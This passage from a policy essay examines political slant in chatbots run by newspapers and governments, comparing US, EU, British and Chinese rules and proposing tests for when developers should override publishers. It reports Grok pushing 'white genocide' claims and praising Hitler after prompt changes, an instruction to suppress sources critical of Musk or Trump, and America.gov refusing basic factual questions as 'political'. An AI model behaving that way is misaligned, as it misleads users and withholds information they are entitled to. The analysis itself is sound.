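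It is less clear who has to see the disclosure. The text in the Federal Register lets vendors be transparent by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data. In practice, vendors send these documents to the agency. But the exception refers to the end user, who on a public website is a citizen with no access to the agency's files.

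The White House budget office explained what vendors must show in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). For every purchase, the agency must request:

- the acceptable use policy
- documentation of the model, such as a summary of its training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

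An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that public chatbots may qualify. The extra material can include the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as the paired prompts Anthropic uses. An agency may also ask about tools for adding its own instructions to the model's. If the vendor didn't train the model, the agency can ask what the vendor changed through its own prompts, filters or further training. A federal agency can therefore see most of the four levers, which are hidden from a newspaper's readers.

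Under the guidance, contracts should make these requirements a condition of payment, so that the agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem. Agencies have since turned the guidance into quite different contract terms. The strictest clause, in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), requires neutral default answers unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Read literally, this clause would bar a chatbot from volunteering a political line even if it had openly announced that line.

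The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, asked for commercial efforts to ensure neutrality in its March 2026 draft clause. The June draft required contractors to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that seriously objected to the draft, which Will (2026) says in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* included the "unbiased AI principles".

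The final version mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. But the government may test the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can stop using it at any time. Contractors also have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. GSA has therefore replaced a hard-to-define duty with a power to stop using the model, which may worry vendors just as much.

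| Rule | In force | What it requires | When a political viewpoint is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and OMB guidance | The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it | Documents showing that the model is truthful and neutral | The user prompts it or can readily see it |
| Department of Energy clause | Since May 2026 | Neutral defaults, bias tests and free repairs | The user explicitly asks for it |
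| GSA clause | Since 19 October 2026 | Reasonable efforts at factual answers | Not defined, but the tests look for "unsolicited" content |
| Pentagon templates | Since 20 October 2026 | Standard wording that buyers adapt to each purchase | As in the order |

The GSA clause also takes precedence over the contractor's own policies and terms of service where the two conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The federal government can write its own terms, whereas a newspaper normally has to accept the developer's usage policy.

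None of these rules applies to a newspaper's chatbot, but they may influence the models newspapers use, because developers sell similar models to everyone. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Anthropic publicizing its neutrality while the administration was campaigning against "woke AI". However, Anthropic began training for even-handedness before the order.

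The government can't use its contracts to control everything a supplier does. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't require groups to adopt its view on prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS. By similar reasoning, an agency can insist on a neutral model for its own staff but probably can't require Google to stop serving partisan newspapers.

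### America.gov: the government as operator

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services using information from about 29,000 government websites. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built it and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and outsiders can't tell which one produced a given answer.

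Associated Press reporters tested the America.gov chatbot on launch day, as reported in ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). When asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot answered that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. It also answered that Trump had already been elected twice, the most the Constitution allows, and that recent warming came largely from human emissions. It called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a name Trump has tried to replace with "Department of War".

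The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It responded that it couldn't answer "political questions", and gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Lotz tried it the next morning, it responded that it did not provide political commentary, "including election results", and did not answer where Barack Obama was born. A colleague of hers in Arkansas asked about the election and got the answer that Biden had won. By the time Lotz published her article that afternoon, she was getting the original kind of answer again.

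Nobody outside the government knows why. A former federal technology official told Lotz that such questions might be borderline cases of what the models treat as too political, so whether they get an answer is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok might also differ in which questions they treat as too political, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI evaluation group, agreed that it could be chance, but said the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. GSA didn't immediately answer Lotz's questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot told her it couldn't share its instructions.

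The refusals started within hours of embarrassing news reports, so a deliberate change is plausible. But if the aim was to protect the president, the change was oddly incomplete, because The Straits Times found that the chatbot was still debunking other Trump claims after it had stopped discussing past elections. Someone may instead have hurriedly instructed it to avoid politics.

If officials did write such an instruction, it isn't clear that they broke any rule. The First Amendment doesn't require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a case about monuments in a public park. The executive order mainly restricts what developers build into models that the government buys, and refusing to say who won an election is not quite the same as answering untruthfully. Congress has long banned agencies from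 spending money on unauthorized propaganda, but a refusal to answer would be an unusual example of it.

Someone who doesn't trust one newspaper's chatbot can try another's, but there is only one federal government to ask about Medicare. From 2027, people are supposed to be able to apply for federal services through America.gov. The public would have good reason to see the instructions given to a chatbot that helps people use those services.

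### The European Union: manipulation and labels

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An openly partisan chatbot that argues from facts would almost certainly be legal. One that claimed to be neutral and invented evidence would come closer to violating the ban, but a regulator would still have to show that changing a reader's opinion of, say, a wage bill was a significant harm.

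Since August 2026, chatbots must also be designed so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated. The label isn't required if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has been reviewed by a person or been under editorial control.

That exception suits an article that an editor has checked. It fits a live chatbot poorly, as does Anthropic's rule on reviewing journalistic content before publication. A publisher might argue that choosing the archive and writing the prompt amounts to editorial control, but the duty to say that a chatbot is an AI would still apply. Readers learn nothing about the model's politics from either label.

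In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to give makers of existing systems extra time to add machine-readable marks to generated content, and to delay the duties for high-risk systems. The high-risk list includes AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, and those duties now start on 2 December 2027. A newspaper's chatbot could fall into this category if the paper told it to urge readers to vote for the paper's candidate, since the entry has no exception for the press. The newspaper might then need to keep logs, manage risks and arrange human oversight. A chatbot that only argues about a bill would probably fall outside this category.

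The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, bars member states from interfering with a media company's editorial policies or decisions. A government that told a newspaper to make its chatbot more balanced would have difficulty justifying that under the Act. The protection may not cover every answer a chatbot generates, because the Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organization of content. As in the United States, the protection doesn't require an AI developer to supply the newspaper.

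The same Act gives media companies some protection when very large online platforms want to take down their content. To qualify, a company must declare that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A publisher whose chatbot answers readers live might hesitate to make that declaration.

### Britain: one rule for television, another for print

British law requires broadcasters to be impartial but lets newspapers take political sides. Under the Communications Act 2003, licensed television and radio news must be duly impartial, "due" meaning appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme. Broadcasters must also keep their own opinions on political controversies and current public policy out of their programmes. A British television channel therefore can't argue on air for the right-leaning paper's position on the minimum wage, though its presenters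 can interview people who do.

Newspapers have no such duty. Most large ones belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation, whose code lets papers campaign and take sides but requires them to distinguish comment from fact. The first pair of answers in the minimum wage example would probably satisfy that code. The second pair is less likely to, because the chatbots state the paper's opinion in the same tone as the facts.

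The broadcasting rules apply to programmes, and Parliament wrote the Act before television channels could offer chatbots that answer questions in their name. The impartiality duty would apply if a presenter read a chatbot's slanted answer on air, but it mostly wouldn't if the same channel put the chatbot on its website. The BBC, however, has its own impartiality standards that extend to its online services.

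### China: official values in every answer

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national and personal virtues. It must not harm the country's image, spread false and harmful information, or incite people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. The rules bind both developers that provide AI through a programming interface and operators that build products on it.

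Chinese officials turned values into test scores in a 2024 technical standard. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, but no more than 5 percent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A developer therefore can't satisfy the regulator by having its model avoid politics altogether, as America.gov briefly did, because the model has to answer political questions in ways the state accepts.

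A Chinese publisher has little control over sources either, since news sites may republish news only from outlets on an official list. It can still choose its chatbot's tone and which approved subjects to emphasize.

These rules can affect publishers elsewhere through Chinese models that anyone can download. An American newspaper that runs one has no legal duty to uphold socialist values, but the training used to pass the Chinese tests may still shape the model's answers. The newspaper would be sensible to test the model with questions about Taiwan before offering it to readers.

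### What each legal system leaves to private rules

- **United States:** Almost everything about a private chatbot, including whether a publisher may hide its political line or leave out inconvenient facts. Defamation and fraud law still apply. Whether the model's output is itself protected speech remains open.
- **European Union:** Which political line a chatbot takes, whether it tells readers about that line, and whether a developer must supply a partisan publisher. Deception that falls short of significant harm is also largely a private matter under the AI Act.
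- **Britain:** The politics of newspapers' chatbots, and mostly those of commercial broadcasters' websites. Separating comment from fact depends on a code that publishers join voluntarily.
- **China:** Style, emphasis and any restrictions stricter than the state's. A developer or publisher can't permit what the official rules forbid.

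## When should the AI developer's rules override the publisher's?

An AI developer has good reason to override a publisher that gives readers wrong voting information, exploits their fears or withholds help in an emergency, but little reason to override one that opposes abortion or uses loaded words. People disagree most about instructions that fall between these, such as instructions to deny an election result, hide an owner's interests or speak for a government. Much of that disagreement is about whom to trust with the decision.

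### The case for leaving it to the publisher

The argument for deference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A free press includes partisan papers, and nobody needs permission to print an editorial.
2. Readers who dislike a paper's chatbot can leave it for another paper or a general chatbot.
3. Only a handful of companies make the leading models. If they vetted editorials, they would hold more power over political argument than any publisher does.
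4. Therefore, a developer should carry out a publisher's political instructions even when it thinks the publisher is wrong.

For much of the 20th century, Mexico's government controlled the supply of newsprint through a state company called PIPSA. It could make editors nervous without censoring an article, because they depended on it for paper. A developer that can switch off a newspaper's chatbot has similar leverage. It also has finer control, because it can make the model refuse to write a single sentence, while a newsprint supplier can only cut off the whole paper.

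The best reply is that a model, unlike newsprint, writes the text. A developer that refuses an instruction limits what its own model will write, but the newspaper can still print the same words under an editor's name, change suppliers or download a model. The second premise also has a gap, because readers leave over a slant only if they notice it. On this view, the argument shows that developers should have few overrides and publish them in advance, but not that they should have none.

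Someone who thinks developers should defer to publishers can answer that changing suppliers won't help if every leading developer adopts the same rule. A national paper might be able to run its own model, but a weekly with four reporters probably can't.

### The case for keeping some limits

The opposing argument starts from how a chatbot differs from a printed page:

1. A chatbot answers each reader privately, so rivals and critics can't see a misleading answer and respond to it.
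2. It can answer thousands of readers at once without an editor checking any of the answers.
3. Readers normally can't see the instructions behind the answers.
4. The developer trained the model that chooses the words and earns money from it, so it shares responsibility for them.
5. Therefore, the developer should keep some limits in force whatever the publisher instructs.

The fourth premise distinguishes the developer from a newsprint supplier. An editor might tell the model in one sentence to argue that all economists oppose the minimum wage bill. The model then picks the examples, writes the paragraphs and answers the reader's objections. A human ghostwriter who knowingly did that would deserve some of the blame.

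The best reply is that the first three premises call for openness, which doesn't require giving the developer a veto. A publisher could make its instructions public and let outside auditors see a sample of answers. Campaigns have also long persuaded voters in private by knocking on doors, and slanted chatbots seem to move opinions only modestly in most realistic settings. The premise of shared responsibility could justify too many refusals. If a developer is answerable for an editorial because its model wrote the words, a cautious developer will have its model refuse to write any controversial one.

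Scale is also an argument against letting the developer overrule the publisher. A newspaper's slant reaches its own readers, but a slant in the model can reach the users of every product built on it.

### Grok in May and July 2025

The company that sets the overrides can slant a model too. This happened conspicuously twice in 2025 with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to people on the social network X. Elon Musk owns both xAI and X.

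Czopek (2025) describes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* how Grok began in May to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. When someone asked whether a claim about a pitcher's pay was accurate, the reply discussed attacks on white farmers and never mentioned baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated", although there is no evidence that South Africa has organized or sponsored killings of white farmers.

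xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that ordered a specific response on a political topic, and promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. xAI didn't reveal what happened to whoever made the change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added instructions for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took it offline.

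Several explanations followed. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. In the apology described in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed outdated code in a recent update, which it said had left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. Willison (2025) quotes a more detailed statement from Grok's account. It says that xAI had removed instructions to see which ones caused the trouble, and had found three:

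- one telling Grok to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- one telling it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in the reply
- one telling it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. According to the statement, together they led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown and to set aside its core values to be engaging.

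The May change was apparently meant to push one political topic. In July, instructions that were mostly about tone seem to have produced extremism that xAI says it didn't want. The July episode also supports limits, because a tabloid could easily put "tell it like it is" in its own prompt. A firm override against praising Hitler would have protected xAI from the effects of its instructions.

xAI attributed the May failure to the prompt for Grok on X and the July one to instructions for the bot there, so it was acting as developer and operator at once. A newspaper building a separate product on the same model would probably have escaped both problems. But a developer can also put a slant into the training, and then every operator inherits it. People spotted Grok's failures quickly because the replies were so strange. A slight tilt in how a model describes tax policy could go unnoticed for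 months.

### Vance and the politics of AI builders

Vice President JD Vance made a broader complaint about developers in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes him as saying that the creators of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, are "extremely progressive in their politics". He said they will "embed their worldview into every search, every chat" unless they are accountable to the American people.

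As an example, Vance said that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. News outlets repeated this without further detail, according to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a digest of the coverage. If Claude made the change against the homeowner's wishes, a developer's values would have overridden a customer's instructions, but if Claude proposed it and the homeowner approved, this would be closer to bad advice.

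Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, replied that Musk, the only exception Vance allowed, is also the only person who has been caught slanting a model. That is a good point about Musk's company, but it is less clearly true of Musk himself, since xAI blamed the May change on someone acting without authorization.

Vance is partly right about the models, because most of them score left of centre on political questionnaires. But their training data may explain this, so a left-leaning answer doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted it.

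According to Semblen, Vance wants Congress to pass free-speech protections for the AI era, and he warned that without them the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. His diagnosis also supports deferring to publishers. If the people who build models share one outlook, a fairly simple remedy is to let a conservative newspaper replace that outlook in its own product, and no official has to decide what "neutral" means.

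Developers were under political pressure before the speech. In March, Defense One (2026) reported that the Trump administration's case against Anthropic rested on the claim that political bias affected the performance of models like Claude. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* objects that groups working with AI companies on election safeguards receive money from left-leaning donors. Anthropic told the outlet that it works with institutions whose funding and affiliations span the political spectrum. A developer under such scrutiny might be tempted to adjust its overrides to suit whoever is in power, which is another reason to keep them few and hard to change.

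### Early enforcement

In 2023, the makers of TUSK, a web browser marketed as pro-free-speech, used OpenAI's technology to build a conservative chatbot named GIPPR, after Ronald Reagan's nickname. It went offline about a month later. In Fox Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims*, TUSK says OpenAI told it that GIPPR broke OpenAI's policies on "deceptive activity and coordinated inauthentic behavior". OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the outlet's questions, so the public account comes from TUSK.

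On that account, the charge is odd. The Washington Examiner's *Partisan AI is a significant problem without an easy solution* describes tests in which GIPPR repeatedly identified itself as conservative, with phrases such as "as a conservative AI, I believe". But TUSK's founder called it the only bot that was "fair and balanced". GIPPR's answers therefore disclosed its viewpoint more clearly than the company's marketing did. An instruction like GIPPR's would now comply with OpenAI's Model Spec.

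Dean.Bot was an easier case under OpenAI's policies. A political action committee supporting Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, hired the startup Delphi to build a bot that talked with voters in his voice. The bot told people it was an AI tool. OpenAI still removed Delphi's account in January 2024 and said Delphi had been "knowingly violating" its ban on political campaigning, according to Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024). Delphi's co-founder said the company had "incorrectly" believed that the terms allowed the clone, giga.law's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate* reports.

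OpenAI doesn't seem to have acted out of a political grudge, since one of the committee's founders had been chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But the ban stopped a labelled bot that apparently deceived nobody about what it was, so a rule against campaigning can block honest as well as dishonest advocacy.

OpenAI took similar action five months later. Victor Miller had filed to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and wanted a chatbot called VIC to make all the political decisions. CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) reports that OpenAI shut down its tools for VIC and one other AI candidate. VIC had no party, so partisanship can't have been the problem.

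Recent action has concerned deception by foreign operations. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans 'false front' influence operations in Russia and Iran* that in October 2026 OpenAI banned operations that had used its chatbot to spread geopolitical messages around the world. Four months earlier, Kendal (2026) had accused AI companies of denying their tools to lawful groups with unpopular views. That column, *Claude shows the future*, is about Claude and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and gives only one side's account.

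There seems to be no public case of a developer cutting off an established newspaper over its chatbot's politics. GIPPR comes closest, but nobody outside the two companies can say whether OpenAI acted because of its viewpoint or for another reason.

### Who reviews the developer?

TUSK had no independent body to appeal to. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel criticizes Anthropic for leaving users in the same position. She points out that its constitution tells Claude to behave well but gives users no rights, appeals or outside review. If Claude refuses a political question, she thinks it should be able to explain why and say whether a milder restriction would have worked.

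In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues argue that people have to enforce a list of values by deciding what "helpful", for example, requires in a particular dispute. AI companies make these decisions out of public view. Skeadas and colleagues contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts and accounts. The Board publishes its reasoning, and Meta has to say publicly whether it will follow the Board's recommendations.

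Nossel sits on that board, and she acknowledges that its powers are sharply limited. Such a board would also be slow for news, since a ruling months later would do little for a paper that lost its chatbot a week before an election. A developer could instead give the paper written reasons immediately, have someone outside the original team review the decision within a day or two, and let an independent body examine the rules themselves more slowly.

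Publishers aren't especially accountable for their politics either. No American regulator reviews whether a newspaper's editorials are fair. But if one newspaper makes a bad decision, readers still have thousands of others. When one of a few AI developers misjudges what counts as deception, the mistake affects every publisher that uses its models.

### Six tests for an override

If overrides should be few, developers need some way to choose them. Six tests seem plausible.

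A developer could have its model refuse when a publisher orders it to make false statements of fact. Anthropic largely endorses this test, and the US government requires truthful answers from the models it buys. OpenAI leaves more of this to its contracts. But newspapers report new facts, and a model trained in the spring may reject a true scoop from the autumn as false. The test is safer if it covers only claims that the publisher evidently knows are false, as when a paper orders its chatbot to say that a wage bill has become law after the paper itself has reported that the vote is next week.

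Another test would stop a chatbot from falsely claiming to be neutral. Researchers' objections to hidden persuasion support this test, and the federal purchasing rules lend it some support too. Anthropic's ban on deceiving users probably covers the clearest cases. But many editors sincerely consider their papers impartial, and some scholars think no model can be fully neutral. Taken literally, the test would stop almost everyone from claiming neutrality, including the AI developers. It works better if it applies only when the chatbot has an explicit political instruction and denies having one.

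OpenAI and Anthropic restrict political messages that exploit an individual's weaknesses. EU law also bans AI that exploits someone's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Such rules risk blocking useful help. If a waitress discussing a bill says she is afraid of losing shifts, explaining how the bill treats restaurants responds to her fear and may be what she needs. A chatbot that keeps returning to her rent and her children to stop her thinking about the evidence is exploiting that fear. A model would have to distinguish these cases using only the conversation.

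Rules against wrong voting information have the broadest support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit at least deliberate deception about voting. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states could ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Polling dates and places are also easy to check, and no political outlook depends on getting them wrong. A model enforcing such a rule would mostly make mistakes about late changes. If a judge rules at 7 p.m. that polls must stay open later and a local paper reports it first, a model relying on the county's outdated web page might block the correct closing time.

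Anthropic also supports a test based on the reader's basic interests. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they can't turn it against those users, for example by making it withhold emergency information or help collect their data illegally. If basic interests included wages or taxes, though, the test would cover most of politics. Supporters of the left-leaning paper think a higher minimum wage would help low-paid readers, while the right-leaning paper's supporters think many of those readers would lose their jobs. A developer that enforced either view would be choosing the paper's editorial position for the publisher.

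The last test is the operator's power or market share. Anthropic worries that AI could help small groups seize power illegitimately. European law requires governments to consider how large media mergers affect the variety of views. Nossel asks how Claude would behave under the control of a political movement or a foreign government. No developer covered here sets a market-share limit for publishers, and such a limit would penalize a popular paper for giving the same answers that a small site could still give. An operator's power is a better reason to apply the other tests strictly than a separate test.

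### Five cases

Each outlet in the table is assumed to declare its outlook openly and give every reader the same answer. The four papers are ordinary, with plenty of competitors. "Depends" means the details discussed below determine the result.

| Case | False facts | False neutrality | Weaknesses; voting information | Basic interests | Power | Where the tests disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
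| A paper opposes abortion | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | They agree |
| A paper denies a certified election result | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | False facts against all the others |
| A paper omits its owner's business interests | Allow | Depends | Allow | Depends | Allow | Possibly on neutrality and basic interests |
| A paper requires loaded terms for migrants | Depends | Allow | Allow | Depends | Allow | Possibly on facts and basic interests |
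| A state broadcaster promotes the government | Depends | Depends | Allow | Allow | Block | Power against at least three others |

The tests for individual weaknesses and wrong voting information block nothing in this table, which is a point in their favour because a developer could enforce them without interfering with ordinary partisan journalism. The power test gives all four papers the same result, whatever they tell their readers.

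**Abortion.** A newspaper's moral position on abortion, for or against, gives a developer no reason to step in, but particular answers might. If the paper ordered its chatbot to say that abortion causes breast cancer, the test for false facts would apply, because large studies have found no such link. If a pregnant reader describes sharp pain and bleeding, the chatbot should tell her to get emergency care, whatever the paper thinks about abortion. Those symptoms can be signs of an ectopic pregnancy, a condition in which the embryo grows outside the womb and which can kill the mother.

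The tests disagree most clearly about the newspaper that denies a certified election result. The claim is false even if the newspaper declares its politics. But because it concerns a past election, it isn't wrong voting information unless the chatbot adds that votes don't count and there is no point in casting one.

Treating a certified election result as final would sometimes be a mistake. In Washington state's 2004 race for governor, officials certified Dino Rossi as the winner by 42 votes after a machine recount, but Christine Gregoire then won after a hand recount. A model that blocked every challenge to the certified result would have prevented a newspaper from correctly disputing Rossi's win.

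A smaller override would handle both situations. The chatbot could state which candidate officials certified as the winner, attribute the dispute to the paper and report the paper's evidence. It would refuse only to present the denial as established fact. This also fits Nossel's suggestion that a model should use the mildest restriction that works.

**The owner's interests.** Suppose the owner of the right-leaning paper also owns a restaurant chain, and the paper tells its chatbot never to mention the restaurants. The chatbot argues against the minimum wage without saying anything false. This would pass most of the tests, although many readers would consider it worse than using a loaded word.

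None of the six tests deals directly with omissions. The neutrality test would apply if the chatbot claimed that the paper's coverage was independent of its owner's business. The basic-interests test would apply if a reader asked about food poisoning at one of the restaurants and the chatbot hid a health warning. Otherwise, a developer could reasonably require, at most, that the chatbot not deny the connection when someone asks. A broader duty to mention every relevant interest would involve the developer in editing each answer.

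AI companies have the same conflict of interest. In February 2025, Grok's displayed reasoning showed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation, Czopek reports. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI, said Musk wasn't involved and reversed the change after users noticed. A newspaper might therefore have been wrong to rely on xAI to prevent omissions about owners.

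**Words for migrants.** One newspaper might require "illegal aliens" and another "undocumented neighbours". A developer that imposed either term on every publisher would be taking a side. In 2013 the Associated Press told its journalists to stop writing "illegal immigrant", but "alien" remains a term in US immigration law.

Some terms, however, make factual claims. In 2003, Britain's then press regulator advised newspapers that nobody could legally be an "illegal asylum seeker", because an asylum seeker's claim is still undecided. The test for false facts could therefore block that phrase while allowing harsher ones that make no legal claim. The basic-interests test might also apply if the chatbot used a term to insult a reader who had said she was a migrant. Anthropic's protection for users' dignity would probably cover that insult, but it wouldn't forbid the paper's usual term in an article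 about border policy.

The power test would block the state broadcaster even if everything it said were true. But it would be hard to write such a test without also blocking the BBC, which receives public money but has legal protection for its editorial independence. A developer would have to ask whether the government appoints and fires the editors, whether critics get airtime and whether independent outlets exist, and its answers would probably annoy several governments.

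The other tests concern conduct. If the broadcaster openly speaks for the government and gets its facts right, they allow its chatbot to promote official policy, just as they allow a party newspaper's. They would block a chatbot that claimed to be independent while following a minister's orders, or that invented crimes by an opposition leader. The operations that OpenAI banned in October failed these tests if they hid who was behind them, as the term "false front" suggests.

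Stricter rules for government operators might still miss part of the problem. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study showing that major models are likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders. A state broadcaster could benefit from that reluctance without writing any political instructions. Five of the tests would then have no instruction to block, and the refusals would come from the developer's own model.
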